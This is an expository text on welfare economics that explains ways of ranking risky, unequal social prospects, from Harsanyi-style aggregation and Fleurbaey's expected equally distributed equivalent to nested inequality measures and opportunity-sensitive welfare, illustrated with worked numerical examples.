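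Mongin and Pivato propose two compromises that treat risks whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as a coin toss, differently from risks whose probabilities people dispute. The first keeps the ex-ante Pareto principle but lets the social ranking of outcomes depend on the state, giving more weight to people who thought that state likely. If the traffic flows towards the mainland, the islanders' utilities have a weight of 0.7 and the mainlanders' 0.3, so the bridge counts as an improvement after all. They suggest that good predictors may deserve some reward, but acknowledge the view that social ethics shouldn't depend on whose guesses were right.

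Their second compromise respects unanimity only for the agreed risks and uses society's own probabilities for the rest, so the government can reject the bridge. But following unanimous preferences about coin tosses is enough to bring back Harsanyi's conclusion. Society must still rank final outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, so an egalitarian can't accept this compromise either.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should follow unanimous preferences only when the options depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Their example was a duel, which both people may want to fight because each expects to win. If society follows this rule, and society and its members all maximise expected utility, then society's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

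Mongin and Pivato object that people can agree on a probability and still be wrong together. Suppose someone draws a card from a deck with a single joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob privately learns that it is not from a red suit. Each now gives the joker a 4% chance, and both would bet against it. An evaluator who averages their probabilities also gets 4%, but their combined information implies that the card is the joker. One could answer that the condition applies only to opinions people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato reply that the opinions relevant to policy are nearly always based on some information already.

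Two other proposals that Mongin and Pivato survey would also block the bridge. Gilboa and other colleagues suggested in 2014 that a unanimous preference should count only if a single set of probabilities would make the change good for everyone. The islanders gain from the bridge only if the chance that traffic flows towards the mainland is above 60%, and the mainlanders only if it is below 40%, so no probability makes both groups gain. Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer required everyone to agree, each using their own probabilities, that every person benefits. The bridge fails this test because, by the islanders' probabilities, the mainlanders lose 3.

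None of these proposals gives an egalitarian grounds to reject the coin flip in favour of 4 each. Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair, and both expect 5 from the flip, so it passes all of these tests. Disagreement about probabilities is a reason to distrust some unanimous preferences, but an ex-post egalitarian also has to overrule people who agree on all the facts.

Mongin and Pivato's compromises assume that society can rank every pair of prospects. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allow both people and society to withhold judgment when the utility functions they find plausible conflict. One of their conditions requires only that society never reverse a unanimous strict preference. If everyone agrees on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes, this condition implies that at least one of society's utility functions is a weighted sum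 of individual ones, but any others can be averse to inequality. An evaluator who keeps both kinds would decline to rank the coin flip against 4 each, which avoids overruling Ann and Bob but does not help an official who has to choose.

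## Can one rule respect both social rationality and individual risk preferences?

No inequality-averse evaluator can satisfy statewise dominance and also follow every unanimous preference between prospects. The reason to overrule a unanimous preference is that some people are certain to lose, which doesn't apply when everyone is equally well off in every state. Fleurbaey therefore keeps dominance and applies the ex-ante Pareto principle only to equally shared risks. He proves that these conditions lead to ranking prospects by the expected value of their equally distributed equivalent (EDE).

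### Three conditions that lead to expected EDE

Fleurbaey's theorem, which he published in 2010, has three premises:

- Statewise dominance.
- Pareto for riskless cases: if two outcomes are certain and everyone has more utility in the first, the first is better.
- Pareto for equally shared risk: suppose that two prospects both leave everyone equal in every state. If everyone's expected utility is higher under the first, the first is better.

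The proof is simplest if we also assume continuity. Suppose a coin toss gives (9, 1) on heads and (8, 2) on tails, and an evaluator ranks riskless outcomes by their geometric mean.

1. Every outcome has an EDE. By riskless Pareto, (10, 10) is better than (9, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) is worse. As we raise the equal level from 0.5 to 10, continuity guarantees a point of indifference, and Pareto guarantees that there is only one. For this evaluator it is 3, and for (8, 2) it is 4.
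2. Replace each outcome with its EDE. A toss between (3, 3) and (4, 4) is exactly as good as the original in each state, so by dominance it is as good overall.
3. Everyone now shares the risk equally and expects 3.5. By the third premise, the new toss is better than a certain 3.4 each and worse than a certain 3.6 each. The original toss is therefore worth 3.5, the average of its two EDEs.

The same steps work for any prospect. Without continuity, a prospect with a higher expected EDE is still better, but the evaluator may break ties by other criteria.

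None of the premises requires society to maximise an expected value. The averaging comes from individuals, whose expected utilities determine the social ranking when everyone is equal. The theorem also leaves the choice of EDE open. A utilitarian can satisfy all three premises by using the mean, and an egalitarian can do so by using the Atkinson or exponential form with any ε or κ. The ex-ante rule fails dominance, and the additive ex-post rule fails the third premise.

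Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from Harsanyi's impartial observer. In their earlier work, the observer had to satisfy independence for accidents of birth, which led to an ex-ante rule. Here the observer must satisfy it for life chances, but for accidents of birth only when the outcome is certain. They also assume that people disagree about which of two outcomes is better unless everyone is indifferent between them, and that no position in society is better than another under every outcome.

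The function inside the EDE is concave exactly when the observer likes life chances at least as much as equivalent accidents of birth. For example, the observer might value being Ann and tossing a coin for a prize at 5, but value an even chance of being Ann with the prize or Bob without it at 3. In the earlier derivation, the same preference expressed a concern for equal chances. If the observer fully accepts independence for both kinds of chance, and society has at least three people with sufficiently varied preferences, only the utilitarian rule remains.

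### When people differ in their attitudes to risk

Fleurbaey's theorem uses the same numbers to compare people's well-being and to evaluate their risks, so people who are equal in every state always agree about a shared risk. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) lets attitudes to risk vary. Suppose Ann is risk-neutral about her well-being, while Bob's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of his well-being. A coin toss will leave both at 9 or both at 1. Ann finds this as good as having 5 for sure, but Bob finds it only as good as having 4 for sure, because the square roots of 9 and 1 average 2, which is the square root of 4.

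A society that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences between equally shared risks must follow a two-stage rule. The evaluator replaces each outcome with its EDE, then ranks the resulting risks by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. With equal weights, the toss is as good as everyone having a level x for sure when x + √x = 5 + 2, so x is about 4.81. The evaluator can still choose any degree of inequality aversion when ranking outcomes that involve no risk.

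A slightly stronger Pareto principle removes that freedom. It also requires society to respect unanimous choices between an equally shared risk and a certain outcome, even an unequal one. Ann and Bob both prefer the toss to any certain outcome that gives them both slightly less than (5, 4) does, and both prefer any certain outcome that gives them both slightly more to the toss. So (5, 4) must be as good as the toss, and its EDE must be 4.81. But this figure depends on Bob's square-root utility. If Bob became more cautious, society might have to change its ranking of outcomes that involve no risk.

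Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that an evaluator who wants to prevent this and never objects to an equalising transfer of well-being must use maximin. Society then judges shared risks as its most risk-averse member does, so the toss is worth 4. An egalitarian who finds maximin too extreme has to accept the weaker Pareto principle or give up expected utility for society.

### Risks that leave everyone's rank unchanged

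Even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, expected EDE can overrule people when nobody gains at anyone else's expense. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, a gamble gives Jim and June either (4, 0) or (9, 4) with equal probability, so Jim expects 6.5 and June expects 2. Suppose the alternative is a certain (6.4, 1.95). Both prefer the gamble, but with the Atkinson form at ε = 0.5, the expected EDE is 3.63 for the gamble and 3.85 for the alternative. The evaluator can't defend overruling them by appealing to what they would want if they knew the result. They would still agree with each other, since the gamble leaves both better off in one state and both worse off in the other.

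Fleurbaey therefore extends the Pareto principle to all prospects in which nobody's rank changes between states. Together with dominance, anonymity and continuity, this leaves only the ex-post generalized Gini rules, which take a rank-weighted sum in each state and average it over the states. If the worse-off person has three times the weight of the better-off one, the gamble is worth 3.13 and the alternative 3.06, so the rule ranks the gamble higher, as Jim and June do.

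The proof builds on expected EDE. If everyone has the same rank in every state, the extended principle lets us replace each person's risky utility with its average without changing the prospect's value. The expected EDE must therefore equal the EDE of people's average utilities. This requires the EDE to be linear across all lists of utilities with the same rank order, with a fixed weight for each rank. When ranks do change, anonymity lets us sort the utilities in each state from lowest to highest, so the same weights apply.

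The extended principle doesn't limit how strongly the evaluator can favour the worst off. If we replace continuity with absolute priority for the worse off in any conflict between two people, we get ex-post leximin. This rule compares the expected utility of the lowest position, whoever occupies it, then of the next lowest, and so on. Utilitarianism is at the other end of the range and weights every rank equally.

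Gini rules still go against people's own risk preferences when luck decides who ends up better off. With the same three-to-one weights, the coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is worth 3, so the evaluator prefers giving each person 4 for certain.

### Ann's gamble and Bob's utility

Expected EDE can also make the evaluation of one person's risk depend on the well-being of someone the risk doesn't affect. If Robinson Crusoe wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island, it seems that Friday's well-being shouldn't matter. But suppose the evaluator takes the lowest utility in each state and averages across states. The climb is then acceptable if Robinson will be worse off than Friday whether or not he falls, or better off either way. If he would be worse off than Friday only if he fell, the climb may count as a change for the worse, even though Robinson expects to gain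 and Friday is unaffected.

Fleurbaey shows how hard this is to avoid with three prospects for Ann and Bob. They contain an arbitrarily small amount, which is 0.1 in this version:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| V | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| V′ | (4.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
| Z | (2.9, 2.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |

In V′, Ann takes a risk alone, which raises her expected utility from 2 to 2.1. If society should respect her choice because it affects nobody else, V′ is better than V. V is better than Z by Pareto for equally shared risk, because each person expects 2 instead of 1.9. So V′ is better than Z. But a geometric-mean evaluator prefers Z's outcome in both states, by 2.9 to 2.86 on heads and by 0.9 to 0.45 on tails, so Z is better than V′ by dominance, which contradicts the earlier ranking. A less inequality-averse evaluator reaches the same contradiction when Ann's utility on tails is closer to zero.

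Expected EDE avoids the contradiction by rejecting Ann's gamble. With the geometric mean, expected EDE is 2 for V and 1.66 for V′. With the exponential form at κ = 0.25, the gamble lowers expected EDE from 2 to 1.93 if Bob's utility is 2, but raises it from 4.77 to 4.87 if his utility is 50.

Suppose we must respect Ann's choice and, more generally, a subgroup's preferences about any risk its members share equally while everyone else is unaffected and bears no risk. Fleurbaey proves that this condition and dominance together imply weighted utilitarianism, under which a prospect with a higher weighted sum of expected utilities is always better.

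The proof for two people starts from expected EDE, which the premises already imply. To respect Ann's choices about her own risks, the EDE must be linear in her utility when Bob's is fixed, and likewise for Bob. It therefore has the form

EDE = c + aU₁ + bU₂ + dU₁U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are Ann's and Bob's utilities in a given state. If both have x, the EDE must be x, so c + (a + b)x + dx² = x for every x. This requires c and d to be zero and a + b to be 1, which leaves a weighted average. With anonymity, the weights are equal.

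This is a more serious problem for egalitarians than Harsanyi's theorem. They can reject Harsanyi's Pareto principle because it requires deferring to people's preferences even when some are bound to lose. That objection doesn't apply here, because the people who take the risk all win or all lose together, and nobody else is affected.

One of Fleurbaey's replies concerns the dead, who are the clearest case of people who bear no risk. Under a Gini rule, later generations can take any equally shared risk that is sure to leave them better off than their ancestors. The rule requires more caution only if they might fall below their ancestors' level, and many people who care about sustainability would agree with that. This reply works less well for the Atkinson form, which penalises Ann's risk even if she is certain to stay above Bob. It also doesn't help with Robinson and Friday, where the comparison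 between them has no obvious bearing on whether the climb is worthwhile.

Another reply is that Bob's utility is information about the final distribution. If an evaluator cares about the worst off and Bob has 2, Ann's gains above 2 can't raise the lowest utility, but her losses can reduce it. Fleurbaey also points out that ranking one prospect below another doesn't mean forbidding it. Stopping people from taking risks may make them miserable, and expected EDE can count that misery against a ban.

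### Sums and products

An egalitarian might settle for a weaker kind of separability. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, require only that the ranking not depend on the utility levels of people who are unaffected and bear no risk, though it may depend on how many such people there are. The requirement does not cover unaffected people who do bear risk, because their luck can change the pattern of inequality. For example, if Bob wins a prize when a fair coin lands heads, Ann's own prospects are the same whether she wins the same prize on heads or on tails, but she and Bob end up equal only if she also wins on heads.

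For expected EDE with anonymity and continuity, this condition leaves the utilitarian sum and a family of multiplicative rules. The inequality-averse members of the family rank prospects by

E[((u₁ + c)(u₂ + c) … (uₙ + c))^(1/n)],

where c is a constant and every u + c must be positive.

The reason is that when Bob's utility is certain, its level must not affect how the evaluator ranks Ann's risks. Each level of Bob's utility gives the evaluator a function of Ann's utility, and two such functions give the same ranking of all risks by expected value only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. So changing Bob's utility can only shift the function, stretch it, or do both. If it only shifts the function, the rule is a sum. Otherwise, adding a constant turns the rule into a product. The power 1/n ensures that when everyone has the same utility, the rule ranks shared risks as each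 person does.

When c is zero, this rule is expected EDE with the geometric mean. Ann's gamble lowers the value from 2 to 1.66 if Bob has 2, and from 10 to 8.28 if Bob has 50. The loss is 17% in both cases, so Bob's utility never affects whether the rule accepts the gamble.

However, Bob's presence does affect how the evaluator values Ann's gamble. If Ann were alone, her gamble would be as good as a certain 2.1. With Bob there, the evaluator treats it as equivalent to giving Ann a certain 1.37. As we add more unaffected people, this figure falls towards 0.64, the geometric mean of 4.1 and 0.1. To apply the rule, we therefore need to know how many people lived in the Bronze Age, though not how well off they were.

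### How averse to inequality can a multiplicative rule be?

When outcomes are certain, the multiplicative rules rank them by the sum of ln(u + c). A positive c makes the rule less averse to inequality than the geometric mean, and as c grows the ranking approaches the utilitarian one. A negative c makes it more averse, but then the rule works only if every possible utility is above −c. So if utility can take any positive value, c can't be negative, and the most inequality-averse option is the Nash product (c = 0), which matches the Atkinson form with ε = 1.

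To go further, we have to restrict the range of utilities. Suppose c = −d, with d positive. Comparing the curvature of ln(u − d) with that of the Atkinson function shows that the rule behaves at utility u like an Atkinson rule with

ε = u/(u − d).

This falls as u rises, so the best-off person's utility sets the limit. The rule is more averse than a given ε above 1 at every level only if all utilities lie between d and d × ε/(ε − 1). The highest possible utility must therefore be less than ε/(ε − 1) times the lowest, which means less than 2 times for ε = 2 and less than 1.25 times for ε = 5. If utilities range from 10 to 19, d = 9.9 gives a rule that is more averse than ε = 2 throughout. If they range from 10 to 21, no value of d works.

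Adding 100 to everyone's utility, which turns a range of 1 to 9 into 101 to 109, doesn't get around this, because ε doesn't mean the same thing on the new scale. At ε = 5, an evaluator facing (109, 101) would give up only about 0.4 units of utility per person for equality, while one facing (9, 1) on the original scale would give up 2 at ε = 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that whether an evaluator may rescale utilities at all depends on what the utilities measure.

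The most inequality-averse multiplicative rule possible takes the geometric mean of people's distances above the lowest possible utility. If utility has no lower bound, no inequality-averse multiplicative rule is available and only the utilitarian sum remains. The exponential form's main advantage is that it works for any utilities, but this doesn't help here because its expected equally distributed equivalent (EDE) depends on the utility of people who bear no risk.

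### An exponential of the total

The multiplicative rules do contain an exponential function, but it isn't the Kolm-Pollak one. With c = 0, the geometric mean in each state is

exp((ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₙ)/n).

The evaluator adds up everyone's logarithms, divides the total by n, applies the exponential once, and then averages the resulting level over states. In the Kolm-Pollak form, the evaluator applies −exp(−κu) to each person's utility before adding, which makes the rule averse to inequality. In the multiplicative rule, the logarithms create this aversion, while the exponential stops the evaluator from being too cautious about shared risks. Without that exponential, the multiplicative rule would become the additive ex-post rule.

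Fleurbaey and colleagues find the same division in their broader framework, which lets people's past chances count towards the value of an outcome. Their axioms allow either a plain sum across people and states or a sum over states of an exponential of each state's total. They then add a condition close to the one in Fleurbaey's theorem on subgroups, which eliminates the exponential version. It requires that if the people affected are equal in every state, the presence of others who bear no risk makes no difference. The remaining rules can't both respect individual preferences about shared risks and take account of final inequality. They conclude that egalitarians must choose among irrationality, paternalism and non-separability.

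Another option is to ignore unaffected people but respect fewer shared risks. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that if society maximises expected utility, we can replace the power 1/n with 1/q, where q is any group size. The evaluator then respects an equally shared risk only if exactly q people bear it. With q = 1, the evaluator averages the product of utilities directly and accepts Ann's solo gamble, whoever else exists. But if Ann and Bob share a toss that leaves both at 9 or both at 1, the products are 81 and 1. They average 41, which is as good as a certain 6.4 each. Ann and Bob both value the toss at only 5, so the evaluator would impose shared gambles that everyone wants to avoid.

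### Equal risks and catastrophes

This preference for shared gambles is related to a conflict that Keeney described in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose an evaluator considers only the number of deaths and maximises the expected value of some function of that number. Keeney proved that if the evaluator prefers to balance risks more evenly between people, the function must be risk-prone, which conflicts with aversion to catastrophes.

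Suppose two people face independent risks of death p and q. Both die with probability pq, and neither dies with probability 1 − p − q + pq. Making the risks more equal while keeping their sum fixed raises pq, so the chances of two deaths and of none rise by the same amount, and exactly one death becomes less likely. For example, if one person is certain to die and the other is safe, there is exactly one death. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the chances of zero, one and two deaths are 25%, 50% and 25%. An evaluator who prefers equal risks must therefore prefer this wider spread in the number of deaths, which conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes.

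Expected EDE favors equal risks. Suppose each of two people has utility 9 if they live and 1 if they die. At ε = 1, the EDE is 9 with no deaths, 3 with one and 1 with two. The first death lowers the EDE by 6 and the second by only 2, because the first also creates inequality and the second removes it. Fleurbaey accepts this result, but a critic could reply that the second victim's life is worth as much as the first's, and that removing inequality poorly compensates for the second death.

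An ex-ante evaluator can avoid Keeney's conflict by looking at each person's chances as well as the number of deaths. If Ann and Bob draw lots to decide who takes on a fatal task, each has the same chance of dying and there is no risk that both die. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) therefore distinguish equity in the process that leads to deaths from equity in the deaths themselves.

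Keeney's result also depends on the risks being independent. In a flood or an epidemic, people's risks are linked. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) sets out when more equal and more closely correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic. If two people each face a 50% risk of death, the chance that both die can be anything from zero to 50%, depending on the correlation.

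It isn't clear which side of the conflict most people favour. An early experiment, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, suggested that a majority cared more about avoiding catastrophes than equalising risks. Rheinberger and Treich's review of studies from several fields, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

### Mixing the two approaches

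An evaluator who cares about both chances and outcomes could average the ex-ante value and the expected EDE. With equal weights and ε = 1, the four policies from the earlier example have these values:

| | Ex ante | Expected EDE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Shared risk | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe equality | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average ranks the coin flip above the fixed gap, as Diamond wanted, and shared risk above the coin flip, as an ex-post egalitarian would. Neither the ex-ante nor the ex-post approach gives both rankings on its own.

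Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, note that the usual rank-based indices can't represent such a mixture, even an average of the expected Gini and the Gini of expectations. They propose a wider family that can, in which the value of a prospect is the lowest of several weighted averages of its entries. *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* derives from a few axioms that the value of a prospect must lie strictly between its ex-ante and ex-post values. Those axioms are for uncertain incomes, so anyone applying them to utilities has to justify them again.

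Fleurbaey objects that mixtures combine the drawbacks of both approaches. The average above ranks the coin flip higher than a certain 3.9 each, although both outcomes of the flip are worse than that, so it violates dominance. It also ranks the flip lower than a certain 4.1 each, although Ann and Bob both expect 5 from the flip, so it violates the ex-ante Pareto principle.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. For any certain level between 3 and 5, dominance and Pareto give opposite rankings of that level and the coin flip, so every rule that ranks one above the other violates one of the principles. The mixture splits the range at 4 and never violates both principles in the same choice. But its defender can't present either principle as binding, and needs another reason to split the range at 4 instead of 3.5 or 4.5.

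Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a more principled mixture that counts people's chances as part of their final well-being. In each state, the evaluator replaces each person's utility with a weighted average of their actual and expected utility, then applies a multiplicative rule. With equal weights, the coin flip's (9, 1) becomes (7, 3), which has a geometric mean of 4.58. The rule ranks shared risk first at 5, followed by the coin flip at 4.58, safe equality at 4 and the fixed gap at 3. It satisfies dominance as long as we judge outcomes by the adjusted utilities, and it respects individual preferences about risks that everyone shares.

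The rule still doesn't fully respect Ann's preference for the gamble in V′. Ann expects 2.1, so her adjusted utility is 3.1 on heads and 1.1 on tails. With Bob at 2, the rule values the gamble at 1.99, slightly less than the 2 that she and Bob would each have without it.

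## Does the result depend on how the population is divided into groups?

Before applying a social welfare function, analysts often sort people into groups, such as regions, ethnic groups or families with similar incomes. With a single Atkinson or exponential function, the result is the same for any grouping, as long as they summarise each group by its own EDE. The result depends on the grouping if they use group averages instead, or if they care more about inequality between groups than within them.

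### Replacing each group by its EDE

Suppose four people have utilities of 9, 4, 4 and 1. The geometric mean is 3.46. An analyst could also calculate it in two steps, first for each group and then across groups:

| Groups | Group EDEs | Overall EDE from these | Group means | Overall EDE from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) and (4, 1) | 6 and 2 | 3.46 | 6.5 and 2.5 | 4.03 |
| (9, 1) and (4, 4) | 3 and 4 | 3.46 | 5 and 4 | 4.47 |

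The two-step calculation works because applying g to a group's EDE gives the average of g(u) over its members. If we weight these averages by group size, we get the average of g(u) over everyone, however we draw the groups. The same is true of the exponential form, which gives 3.62 for both groupings at κ = 0.25.

If a policy raises one group's EDE and leaves everyone else's utility unchanged, the overall EDE must therefore rise, a property economists call subgroup consistency. It lets each region calculate its own EDE without sharing data on individuals. Generalized Gini rules lack this property because a person's rank within a group can differ from their rank in the whole population. With δ = 2, the Gini EDE of the four people is 3, but combining group EDEs gives 2.63 for the first grouping and 3.25 for the second.

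Using group means leaves out all the inequality inside each group, so the overall EDE comes out too high. Figures in Berger and Emmerling (2017), *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents*, suggest how much this can matter. They treat everyone in each of 147 countries as having that country's average consumption in 2014, and get an Atkinson index of 0.331 at ε = 1. For household income within the United States alone, they cite a figure of 0.449 for 2015. As a rough illustration, if every country were as unequal as the United States, the global index would be 1 − 0.669 × 0.551 = 0.63, almost twice the figure based on country averages.

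### Different aversion within and between groups

Some evaluators want the grouping to matter. They may think that a gap between ethnic groups, or between the children of rich and poor parents, is worse than an equally large gap between people from the same background. They can express this with a nested function, which has one degree of aversion within groups, ω, and another between them, β:

Group EDE = (mean of u^(1−ω) within the group)^(1/(1−ω))

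Overall EDE = (mean of (group EDE)^(1−β) across groups)^(1/(1−β))

When β equals ω, this is an ordinary Atkinson function. *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others* (Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine, 2024) derives the function for incomes, with β at least as high as ω.

Berger and Emmerling (2020), in *Welfare as Equity Equivalents*, use nested functions more generally, with separate degrees of aversion to inequality between people, over time and across states of the world. They prove that the order of averaging matters only when these degrees differ. For example, the order does not affect the additive ex-post rule, which applies the same g to people and states. With groups, only one order is possible, because an evaluator has to summarise the people in a group before comparing it with others.

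The main axiom that Fleurbaey and colleagues use concerns transfers that increase inequality. Suppose one group is better off than another at every rank, and someone in the better-off group gains at the expense of a poorer person. Under the axiom, this transfer is worse if the loser belongs to the worse-off group than if the loser has the same rank in the better-off group. An ordinary Atkinson function also satisfies the axiom, because the loser from the worse-off group is poorer. The axiom therefore rules out being less averse to inequality between groups than within them, but it doesn't require being more averse.

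We can see how much the dividing lines matter by applying a nested function with ω = 1 and β = 2 to the same four people:

| Groups | Overall EDE |
|---|---|
| Everyone in one group | 3.46 |
| (9, 1) and (4, 4) | 3.43 |
| (9, 4) and (4, 1) | 3 |
| Each person in a separate group | 2.48 |

A policy that gives everyone 3.2 is worse than this distribution under the first two groupings and better under the last two, although nobody's utility depends on the grouping. If β is above ω and the evaluator weights groups by size, dividing a group further cannot raise the EDE, because the evaluator then applies β instead of ω to any gap between the new subgroups. An analyst with more detailed data on people's backgrounds will therefore tend to report lower welfare for the same society.

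The nested function makes the value of helping someone depend on the other members of their group. A small gain to a person with utility u has a weight proportional to

u^(−ω) × (group EDE)^(−(β−ω)).

In the third row, each group contains a person with utility 4. A gain to the person in the poorer group counts three times as much as an equal gain to the person in the richer group, because the group EDEs are 2 and 6. The function is separable between groups but not between individuals.

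It also conflicts with two of the basic principles, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton. Anonymity implies that exchanging the people with 4 and 1 between groups should make no difference, but the exchange raises the EDE from 3 to 3.43. For Pigou-Dalton, suppose one group has utilities of (18, 2) and the other has (3, 3). The group EDEs are 6 and 3, and the overall EDE is 4. If 0.5 is then moved from one of the people with 3 to the person with 2, both end up with 2.5, but the overall EDE falls to 3.89 because the gap between the groups has grown. Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, find a similar tension between prioritarianism and equality of opportunity. They conclude that the two are compatible only if we limit the cases to which anonymity and Pigou-Dalton apply.

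Whether these limits are acceptable depends on what distinguishes the groups. If people's background explains why one group earns less, an evaluator can argue that the gap is unfair in a way that gaps within groups are not. However, Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that differences within groups may also reflect unrecorded circumstances, such as genetic characteristics. That is one reason to keep ω above zero. When the groups are countries, some people favour the opposite pattern, with more aversion to inequality within countries than between them, because solidarity is weaker across borders.

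Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the choice of ω affects comparisons in practice. They divide households in a long-running US survey into six ethnic groups. From 2000 to 2002, average income rose. Welfare also rose with β = 1 and ω = 0, which ignores inequality within groups, but it fell with ω = 0.5.

They also compare France, Germany, Italy and Spain, grouping people by gender, place of birth and their parents' education and occupations. In 2005, Spain was the most unequal of the four countries with ω = 1 but the least unequal with ω = 0. When β = 1 and ω = 0, the index was rarely more than 20% of total income inequality, but when ω = 0.5 it was more than half.

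An algorithm chose the European groups by looking for the divisions that best predict income. Such a method may find more divisions in a larger sample, and the 2005 data cover about 34,000 people in Italy but only 8,000 in Germany. Some of the measured difference between countries could therefore be due to sample size.

### Welfare based on opportunities

Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, treat the distribution of income within a group as the prospects of each of its members. They define groups by circumstances beyond people's control, such as parental income. Two societies can have the same overall distribution of income even if birth determines who gets the high incomes in one and everyone has the same chances in the other. A utilitarian is indifferent between these societies, but Wienand and colleagues want a function that favours the one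 with equal chances.

They first calculate each group's expected utility and then apply an exponential EDE across groups:

V = −(1/θ) ln(sum over groups of q × exp(−θU)).

Here q is a group's share of the population, U is the group's expected utility, and θ measures aversion to inequality of opportunity. The parameter θ plays the same role as κ, but applies to groups instead of people. At θ = 0, V is the average utility of the population. As θ grows, V approaches the expected utility of the worst-off group.

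To derive this function, Wienand and colleagues start with equally sized groups and assume that the ranking is complete and continuous. They also assume Pareto, separability and anonymity, applied to groups instead of individuals. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which group has which prospects. One might object that it does matter, because if the children of the poor did well and the children of the rich did badly, families' fortunes would even out over time. Wienand and colleagues reply that they are evaluating the opportunities of people, not of dynasties.

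Another axiom requires aversion to inequality of opportunity. If one group has an 80% chance of a high income and another has a 60% chance, giving both a 70% chance must not make things worse. This change leaves the overall distribution of income the same, so the axiom concerns only how chances are divided between the groups.

The last axiom is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, applied only to societies where every group has the same prospects. It leads the evaluator to judge each group's prospects by expected utility. The utility function expresses the evaluator's own judgments and need not match anyone's attitude to risk. With at least three groups, these axioms together give the formula g⁻¹(mean of g(U)), where U is a group's expected utility and g is increasing and concave.

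### The axiom that leads to the exponential form

A stronger independence axiom makes g exponential. Suppose a lottery assigns half of all jobs without regard to background, and the government must choose between two systems for assigning the rest. The axiom requires that the government's choice not depend on how much the lottery jobs pay.

Everyone has the same chance of a lottery job, so raising the pay of these jobs adds the same amount to each group's expected utility. If this raise must not change the ranking, the ranking must be translation invariant, which implies the exponential form for groups, just as it does for individuals.

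Someone could reject this axiom by arguing that background matters less when the lottery jobs pay well, because then no group has poor prospects. An Atkinson function of expected utilities fits that view, since it gives less weight to a given gap when utilities are higher.

Two more axioms are that more income is better and that multiplying all incomes by the same number, as when we convert them to another currency, leaves the ranking unchanged. If θ is above zero, utility must then be the logarithm of income, because multiplying incomes leaves the gaps between groups' expected utilities unchanged. With square-root utility, for example, multiplying incomes by 4 would double those gaps, and the same θ would imply a stronger relative aversion to them.

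With log utility, each group's expected utility is the logarithm of its geometric mean income. If we weight groups by size, the link between the exponential and Atkinson forms means that V ranks societies the same way as a nested Atkinson function of income with ω = 1 and β = 1 + θ. So V penalises income inequality within groups, but only because marginal utility diminishes.

### A worked example

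Wienand and colleagues illustrate their framework with a society where 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor parents. Everyone earns either $1 or $2. The chance of earning $2 is 90% for people with rich parents and 40% for people with poor parents, so half the population earns each amount.

With log utility, the expected utilities are 0.9 × ln 2 = 0.624 for the richer group and 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.277 for the poorer group. Their average, weighted by population, is 0.347. At θ = 2,

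V = −(1/2) ln(0.2 × exp(−1.248) + 0.8 × exp(−0.555)) = −(1/2) ln(0.517) = 0.330.

This is as good as everyone having $1.39, compared with $1.41 for a utilitarian. Average income is $1.50, so most of the shortfall comes from diminishing marginal utility and only about two cents from unequal opportunities. As θ grows without limit, the $1.39 falls only to $1.32, the geometric mean income of the poorer group.

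### Choosing the least favourable weights

We can get the same value by letting the evaluator choose how much weight to give each group. Wienand and colleagues prove that, when θ is above zero, V is the lowest possible value of

sum of p × U + (1/θ) × sum of p × ln(p/q),

where the weights p must add up to 1. The first part is average utility with the new weights, which is lower if the worse-off groups get more weight. The second part is a penalty for moving away from population shares. The sum of p × ln(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

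In the example, three choices of weights give these results:

| Weight on the poorer group | Average utility | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, its population share | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| 89% | 0.316 | 0.014 | 0.330 |
| 100% | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.389 |

The lowest total is at a weight of 8/9, or about 89%. In general, the best weight for each group is proportional to q × exp(−θU). To see why, write p* for these weights after scaling them to add up to 1. With a little algebra, the expression above becomes

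V + (1/θ) × sum of p × ln(p/p*).

The second term is now the divergence between p and p*, so it is lowest, at zero, when the two are equal.

These weights also measure how much V rises when a group's expected utility rises slightly. The richer group's weight is 1/9, or 0.56 times its population share, while the poorer group's is 1.11 times its share. A small gain in utility therefore counts twice as much for someone with poor parents as for someone with rich parents. A higher θ reduces the penalty, so the evaluator can move more weight to the poorer group.

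### Splitting a group

Real groups differ in size, so Wienand and colleagues add an axiom that splitting a group into two parts with the same distribution of income leaves the ranking unchanged. They also assume that duplicating the whole population leaves it unchanged, and that the ranking changes continuously with population shares. An evaluator can then divide groups of different sizes into many parts of equal size, apply the earlier result to these parts and add them up. Each group's weight in the formula is therefore its population share.

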